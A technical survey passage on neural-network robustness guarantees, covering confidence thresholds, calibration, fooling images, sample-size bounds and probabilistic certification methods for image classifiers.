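An engineer who wants to rule out every change of class must use the highest of a digit's nine thresholds, so the averages understate the confidence needed. For pixel changes of 0.1, the average threshold is at least 80%, while the dataset maximum is 73%. If the dataset maximum gives each digit equal weight, as the thresholds do, then for at least one digit, no image in the dataset is classified with enough confidence to rule out every change of class.

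Adversarial training looks more useful when each network's threshold is compared with its confidence on actual images than when the thresholds are considered alone. For brightness changes of up to 0.25, the network trained without it has a threshold of about 55%, but its most confident images reach only 45%, so its guarantee covers none of them. The otherwise identical network trained adversarially has a lower threshold and more confident images, so its guarantee covers some of them.

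Across all experiments, VHAGaR's upper bound averages 0.9 times the dataset maximum and ranges from 0.02 to 3.1 times. Without rotations and shifts, the average is 0.69. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen correctly describe the thresholds as overlapping with the data, but a threshold at 69% of the maximum could still exclude most images. An engineer would need to know the share of images above each threshold, but the paper's tables give the highest confidence of any image instead.

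### Calibration is about correctness

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration makes a threshold easier to interpret, but an input classified with high confidence can still be close to a decision boundary.

Suppose the correct class in the one-input example is A for every x ≥ 0 and B otherwise. The network is then always right for any k, and its calibration improves as k grows because its confidence gets closer to 1. But it fails class stability at τ = 0.75 and ε = 0.5 when k = 10. It passes vacuously when k = 0.2, although it is then badly calibrated. Calibration and class stability can therefore conflict, at least where classes meet with no ambiguous inputs between them.

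Researchers have mostly found that neural networks are overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate and had an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. The older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with a gap of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these gaps to 0.016 and 0.021. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites evidence that recent models without convolutions are among the best calibrated, whereas Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated on four medical datasets. The *ADS-C* figures alone do not show overconfidence, because a median confidence near 1 is overconfident only if accuracy is lower.

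ConvNeXt is underconfident, so temperature scaling has to raise its scores. More inputs then exceed any fixed τ above 0.5, which makes class stability and agreement harder to satisfy. The scaling would also increase Δ for the scores. An engineer should therefore verify the network after calibration or convert the threshold.

Recalibration can also make calibration worse when conditions change. On heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling increased the calibration error of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.018 at the second-highest severity and 0.034 at the highest. A proof of class stability would still hold after such a change because it concerns the network, not the data, but predictions above τ might no longer be correct as often as the operator expects.

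### High confidence far from the data

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) restates a result by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so the gap between two scores can keep growing as the input moves farther out. In the one-input example without limits on x, the confidence approaches 1 as x increases, whether or not the training data included similar inputs.

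The result applies to ReLU networks on unbounded inputs, but meaningless images with valid pixel values can also produce high confidence. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a black image and repeatedly changed one random colour value, keeping the change if it raised the confidence for a chosen class. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 98.0% for ResNet-50, with only 1.25% of the pixels changed, and 99.6% for the transformer ViT-B/16, with 3.62% changed.

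High confidence on a nearly black image does not by itself violate class stability, because the image could be far from any boundary. Whether these images are a problem depends on the permitted perturbation. Two of the ResNet-50 images for different classes typically differ in at most about 2.5% of their pixels. If an attacker may set that many pixels to any value, such pairs would violate both class stability and agreement at thresholds just below 0.98. If every pixel may change only slightly, the experiment does not show whether the images are a problem.

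Confident predictions on meaningless inputs affect the definitions in different ways:

- Class stability has to protect those inputs as well. If some of them are near a boundary, the minimal robust margin rises and fewer real images qualify.
- Agreement fails only if a confident meaningless input has a confident neighbour of another class.
- An output-change bound ignores confidence, so these predictions do not affect it directly.

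One remedy is to train the network to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes the usual method, which adds a penalty for confidence on substitutes such as noise, corrupted images and pictures from unrelated datasets. If the network stays confident on real images, a lower threshold may be enough for class stability. But the penalty applies only to the samples chosen for training. Gupta and colleagues retrained networks with fooling images as an extra class. With three times as many attempts, they again reached median confidences of 99.7% and nearly 100%.

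Confidence can also mislead close to the data. Kalita and Singh found that on clean images, softmax confidence detected errors better than checking whether predictions stayed the same under their six mild changes. Under attacks of up to 2/255 per pixel, confidence was worse than chance at separating attacked images from clean ones. In a random pair of one attacked and one clean image, the attacked image had the lower confidence only about 37% of the time. A system that rejects its least confident predictions would therefore tend to reject clean images before attacked ones.

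### What a failed proof shows

A defender of class stability can reply that the definition should catch these cases. If an operator acts on every prediction above 75%, a network that is 77% confident at 0.3 but changes class at −0.2 gives the operator a false sense of safety. The same decisions would pass at a different scale, but the operator sees the confidence at the scale actually in use. In the COMPAS counterexample, the network was almost 97% confident in a prediction that changed for a similar person of another ethnicity, which is a defect under any reasonable reading.

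The reply is convincing for a system that uses confidence to decide which predictions to trust. It is weaker if the system uses only the class, since the networks with k = 1 and k = 4 then behave identically. A counterexample made of meaningless pixels shows that the network's confidence is unreliable on that input, but this matters only if the system could receive such an input.

The reply also applies only when verification finds a counterexample, which gives an engineer two inputs to examine. A successful proof may mean that the network is robust or merely that its scores are too low to reach the threshold.

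## Which inputs the guarantee must cover

Output-change bounds, class stability and agreement all apply to pairs of inputs from a domain D, but none of them specifies D. It can be a chosen region or every possible input, including images of meaningless pixels. Whether a system could receive such images depends on who supplies its inputs. Some researchers replace D with a probability distribution, and the guarantee then covers most of the inputs the system is likely to receive.

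### Every possible input or only the meaningful ones

The most obvious reason to cover every input is that an attacker who controls the input can submit anything, including patterns that no camera would produce. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen cover all images for another reason. They could in theory restrict their guarantee to meaningful images, but this would require a formal description of those images, which in general nobody has. They treat the result as a safe overestimate, because if every image above a margin threshold keeps its class, then so does every meaningful image above it.

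A guarantee that also covers meaningless inputs may have a higher threshold than meaningful images alone would require. This could explain part of the gap between the thresholds from the VHAGaR verifier and the lower ones suggested by attacks on dataset images. The rest may come from meaningful images that the dataset does not contain.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, argue against giving all inputs equal weight. Most arrays of random pixels look like static, so measuring robustness over the whole input space mostly measures it on static. The counterexamples found this way may also be meaningless, which makes them less useful for improving the network. Meaningless inputs can also weaken worst-case guarantees by raising both the output-change bound and the threshold for class stability.

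A region is a good compromise when someone can describe it. ACAS Xu takes five numbers with known operating ranges, so D can be the box that those ranges define. A region is harder to describe for tables of personal data. The definition Athavale and colleagues used in 2024 covers all combinations of values, which could include a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. For photographs, nobody can write down ranges that separate pictures from noise.

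Published proofs differ greatly in which inputs they cover, even when the papers use the same word, "global". VHAGaR's results apply to every image with valid pixel values. TwoSafe's ACAS Xu results hold only for a restricted box of flight states, which leaves out most of the situations an aircraft could meet.

The definition must also specify whether x′ has to belong to D. If D contains only natural photographs, requiring both x and x′ to be in D would exclude most adversarial examples, because adversarial noise usually produces an image that no camera would produce. A more useful version takes x from D and lets x′ be any input within ε of x.

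### How many samples a guarantee needs

With a probability distribution in place of D, an engineer can estimate how often the network fails by testing a sample. The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If someone draws s inputs independently and each either passes or fails, the observed failure rate differs from the true rate by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2st²). Setting this equal to α, the accepted chance of being misled, gives

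s = ln(2/α) / (2t²)

For an error of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence, t and α are both 0.01. Dividing ln(200) ≈ 5.298 by 0.0002 gives 26,492 inputs. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or neurons, so 26,492 inputs are enough for a network of any size. But reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many inputs.

Suppose all 26,492 inputs pass. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^26,492, which falls below 1% once p exceeds about 1 in 5,750. A perfect result is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 5,750. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 5,750 images in just over three minutes.

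### Random changes to random inputs

Three of the definitions choose both x and x′ at random. The earliest, from *Robustness of Neural Networks*, belongs to the output-change family. It draws both inputs from the distribution D and requires that

Pr(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − p

This is the Lipschitz condition for all but a share p of nearby pairs. To check it, the paper's algorithm works backwards from the outputs of two copies of the network to find regions that contain every pair violating the condition. It then samples pairs from these regions, which wastes fewer samples than drawing from the whole space, and weights them by how likely they are under D. If D is unknown, the paper recommends using a standard distribution instead. The paper has no results because the researchers were still implementing the algorithm when they published.

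Taken literally, the definition does not suit photographs, because two independently drawn photographs are almost never within ε of each other. Even the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are several times the usual ε apart. The few pairs that meet the condition would probably be near-duplicates, and the guarantee would not cover the small artificial changes that robustness research is mostly about.

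Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, avoid this by drawing only x from the data and letting x′ be a random point around it. Their definition also limits output change, but for one class ℓ at a time:

score for ℓ = Pr(|confidence_ℓ(x) − confidence_ℓ(x′)| < Δ)

Here x is a random image from a set that represents class ℓ, and x′ is a random point within ε of x. A score of 99% means the confidence for that class changes by Δ or more in 1% of such pairs.

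They tested a network with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class, with ε = 0.04 and Δ = 0.07. For every correctly classified image, their tool samples nearby points, records the confidence given to wrong classes and fits a normal distribution to estimate how often a jump occurs. It averages the results over the images. Each class took less than 21 minutes. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

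Levy and colleagues conclude that airplanes are significantly more robust than the other classes, but for that class they concentrated on pictures of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200. The result could have been different for biplanes or fighters. The permitted error of five percentage points is also far larger than the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest scores.

Another weakness of the error estimate is its assumption about the range of scores. Levy and colleagues report that the chance of an error above five points is less than 0.16% for ships and smaller still for other classes. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a range for each image's score. With the full range from 0 to 1, a sample of 100 images gives a limit of 2e^(−0.5) ≈ 1.21 on that chance, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Reaching 95% confidence would take 738 images per class.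 They got their much smaller figures by assuming that every score lies within five standard deviations of the average. A few unusual images with very low scores would break that assumption, and a sample of 100 might contain none of them.

The third definition is about the class. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, define "tower robustness" as the probability that a random point near a random input gets that input's correct label:

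Pr(class(x′) = truth(x)), with x′ drawn at random from within ε of x

Tower robustness has no confidence threshold. It is named after the tower law, which states that averaging within each neighbourhood and then over neighbourhoods gives the overall average. In the one-input network with scores x and 0, if the correct class also changes at 0 and inputs are spread evenly from −5 to 5, tower robustness at ε = 0.5 is 97.5%, while only 90% of inputs keep their class under every permitted change. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and keep their class under every permitted change can never exceed tower robustness, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness.

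To get bounds from samples, Mu and Lim test each image with random neighbours. An image passes if an exact binomial test shows that at most a share κ of its neighbours get a wrong label, with a chance of at most α that the test is mistaken. With κ = α = 0.1, their default, 22 neighbours are enough if all of them get the correct label, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. If a share q of the images pass, tower robustness is at least

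(1 − κ)(q − α) / (1 + α)

At the default settings this is at most 73.6%, even if every image passes. The derivation has a sign error. Correcting it changes the denominator to 1 − α and raises the limit to 90%, so the published bound is valid but lower than necessary.

Mu and Lim compared six training methods on 10,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the best method, which was designed for this kind of average robustness, had a lower bound of over 90.6%. That figure must come from smaller κ and α than the defaults. Ordinary adversarial training came second with slightly more than 80%. Small-box, which trains networks so that a verifier can prove local robustness, had one of the lowest bounds. Evidently, a network can do well against the worst change and badly on this measure, or the reverse.

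### Failures near the true class boundaries

The probabilistic definition of Li and colleagues belongs to the class-based family. They draw x from a distribution and measure the probability that some x′ within ε of it is a failure, which they call the robustness risk. A failure can mean three things:

- The network gives x′ a class other than the correct class of x′.
- The network gives x′ a class other than the correct class of x.
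- The network gives x′ a class other than the one it gives x.

The choice matters because the network's decision boundary is rarely in exactly the right place. In the one-input example, suppose the network changes class at 0 but the correct class changes at 0.3. Inputs are again spread evenly from −5 to 5, and ε = 0.5.

The network misclassifies inputs between 0 and 0.3, so the classification risk is 3%. Another 7% of inputs are correctly classified but lie within 0.5 of the network's boundary. Li and colleagues call this the boundary risk. The second kind of failure includes only these two groups, so its risk is 10%. The first kind also includes inputs between 0.5 and 0.8. For example, the input 0.7 is correctly classified and too far from 0 to change class, but it is within 0.5 of 0.25, which the network misclassifies. This ground-truth boundary risk adds 3%, for a total of 13%. The third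 kind does not depend on the correct class, and its risk in this example is also 10%.

If no inputs between −1 and 1 occurred, all of these risks would be zero. Li and colleagues want a distribution like this, with no inputs near the true boundaries, so that a network can in principle reach zero boundary risk. The stepping argument no longer applies when the domain has such gaps. But the guarantee then does not cover ambiguous inputs, such as a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7.

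They get their distribution from a probabilistic program, which generates new examples of a given class by making a series of random choices fitted to real examples. The one they used generates handwritten characters in 50 classes. They assume that the examples from an ideal program stay far enough from the true class boundaries, but they did not measure whether theirs do.

Since few networks have zero risk, Li and colleagues also allow a small share t of the points around a character to fail. Using the third kind of failure, they measure the share of characters that stay within this allowance. Plain sampling cannot do this when t is tiny, because 100,000 random changes to a character have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting failures that fill 10⁻¹⁰ of its neighbourhood.

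They therefore used multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. It starts with random changes, keeps the tenth that come closest to changing the predicted class, and generates new changes from those. It repeats this until some of them change the class. Each stage reaches changes about ten times rarer than the last, so ten stages reach failures with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰. To save time, Li and colleagues ran splitting on only some of the characters and used a regression to predict the results for the others.

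| Method | Characters tested | Robust at t = 10⁻⁵ | Robust at t = 10⁻¹⁰ | Robust at t = 10⁻¹⁵ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 96.7% | no failures found | no failures found | 7,357 s |
| Splitting | 70 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 7,262 s |
| Splitting on 60, regression for 740 | 800 | 95.0% | 86.4% | 73.5% | 6,878 s |

About a quarter of the characters had failures that fill more than 10⁻¹⁵ of their surroundings, and plain sampling did not detect this. Li and colleagues say the method gives a Hoeffding-type guarantee that the estimated risk is close to the true risk with high probability. Strictly, that requires knowing whether each sampled character passes, but they had only a prediction for 740 of the 800 characters. The estimates still varied little when they repeated the experiment 30 times.

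### A certificate for each level of confidence

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, turned class stability into a probabilistic guarantee. Let distance(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different class. For a confidence threshold τ, they require

Pr(distance(x) < ε, given that confidence(x) ≥ τ) < p

Among inputs that the network classifies confidently, then, fewer than a share p can change class within ε. Unlike the definitions based on random changes, this one considers the worst x′ near each sampled x. The procedure has three steps:

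1. Draw s inputs and find the distance and confidence of each. An attack or a local verifier supplies the distance.
2. Check that none of them has both a confidence of at least τ and a distance below ε. If so, such inputs have a probability below a small number r.
3. Use the same sample to show that at least a share c of all inputs reach the confidence τ. The failure rate among confident inputs is then below r/c.

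In the main experiments with an attack, r was 0.0001 and c was 0.01, so the certificate limits failures to 1% of confident inputs. The accepted chance of a misleading sample was also 1%, half of it for step 2 and half for step 3. Leaving out a term that is negligible here, the sample size for step 2 has to satisfy

s ≥ 2/(r ln 2) × (ln(1/α) + 2 ln(2s)), with α = 0.005

The smallest solution is 989,534 inputs. If an engineer fixed one ε and one τ in advance, about 53,000 inputs would be enough, because (1 − 0.0001)^53,000 is about 0.005. The larger sample covers every combination of ε and τ at once, so the engineer can look at the results first and then read off the certified distance for any confidence level that occurs often enough in the sample.

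Blohm and colleagues made 230 runs on 40 networks that classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The largest network had 9.5 million parameters, far more than any exact verifier for class stability has handled. Each run on it took 39 minutes after ordinary training and about five hours after adversarial training. In the runs that used a local verifier instead of the attack, a looser limit of 5% reduced the sample to 31,635 inputs.

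Blohm and colleagues then checked each certificate against 10,000 test images. It held in 211 runs and appeared to fail in 19, or 8%, although with a 1% chance of a misleading sample, only about two failures would be expected. They suggest that many of the failures came from a few sets of validation images that differed from the test data. Without those sets, 5 of 180 runs failed. That failure rate is too low, because the sets were dropped for failing, but some failures may also be due to chance in the test. At the highest confidence levels, only about 100 test images qualify, so two bad ones are enough to exceed the 1% limit.

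The samples were not really independent draws either, because Blohm and colleagues created them by adding random noise to validation images. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so most of the 989,534 samples must be variations on the same originals. In the runs that used an attack, the measured distances could be too large, because an attack does not always find the nearest input of another class. The local verifier gives a distance within which the class provably stays the same, so it does not have this problem.

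### Failures that sampling misses

How easily a failure escapes a sample depends mainly on how the method chooses x′.

| Source | Family | Choice of x | Choice of x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robustness of Neural Networks* | Output change | Random | Random, from the same distribution |
| Levy and colleagues | Output change | Random image of one class | Random point near x |
| Mu and Lim | Class | Random | Random point near x |
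| Li and colleagues | Class | Random generated character | Random points near x, with a search for rare failures |
| Blohm and colleagues | Class, above a confidence threshold | Random | The nearest failure that an attack or verifier finds |

Testing random points near an image is a poor substitute for attacking it. Consider a classifier whose margin is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with all weights of equal size w. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε can lower the margin by 3,072wε by moving every value in the harmful direction. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they typically move the margin by only about 32wε. An image with a margin of 1,500wε is therefore easy to attack, but a random change would have to move the margin almost 47 times as far as usual to cause a misclassification, and no feasible sample would include such a change. Real networks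 are more complicated, but Casadio and colleagues also observed that random perturbations almost never revealed the failures that attacks found.

Random changes are a reasonable test if the concern is sensor noise. Only the certificate of Blohm and colleagues comes close to what is needed against an attacker, and it assumes that the attacker cannot choose the input x. An attacker who can photograph a road sign from a hundred angles can search for the 1% of confident inputs that the certificate does not cover.

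### When the data change

All of these guarantees hold only for the distribution that supplied the sample. Blohm and colleagues worked out what happens when the system's real inputs come from a different one. They measure the difference by the total variation distance Λ, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The limit on the failure rate among confident inputs then rises from r/c to

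(r + Λ) / (c − Λ)

With their main settings, the limit is 1% when Λ = 0, 12% when Λ = 0.001, and over 100% when Λ = 0.005. After a change of half a percentage point in the data, the old sample can therefore no longer certify the network, though the network may still be robust. Their looser settings tolerate a Λ of up to about 0.024.

Λ is usually impossible to measure for photographs, and it can be large even when the difference looks trivial. If a new camera blurs every image slightly, hardly any of its images could have come from the old camera, so Λ is close to 1. The engineer would then have to draw a new sample and repeat the tests. A proof that covers every possible image would still hold, because its domain already included the blurred images, though fewer of them might reach the confidence threshold.
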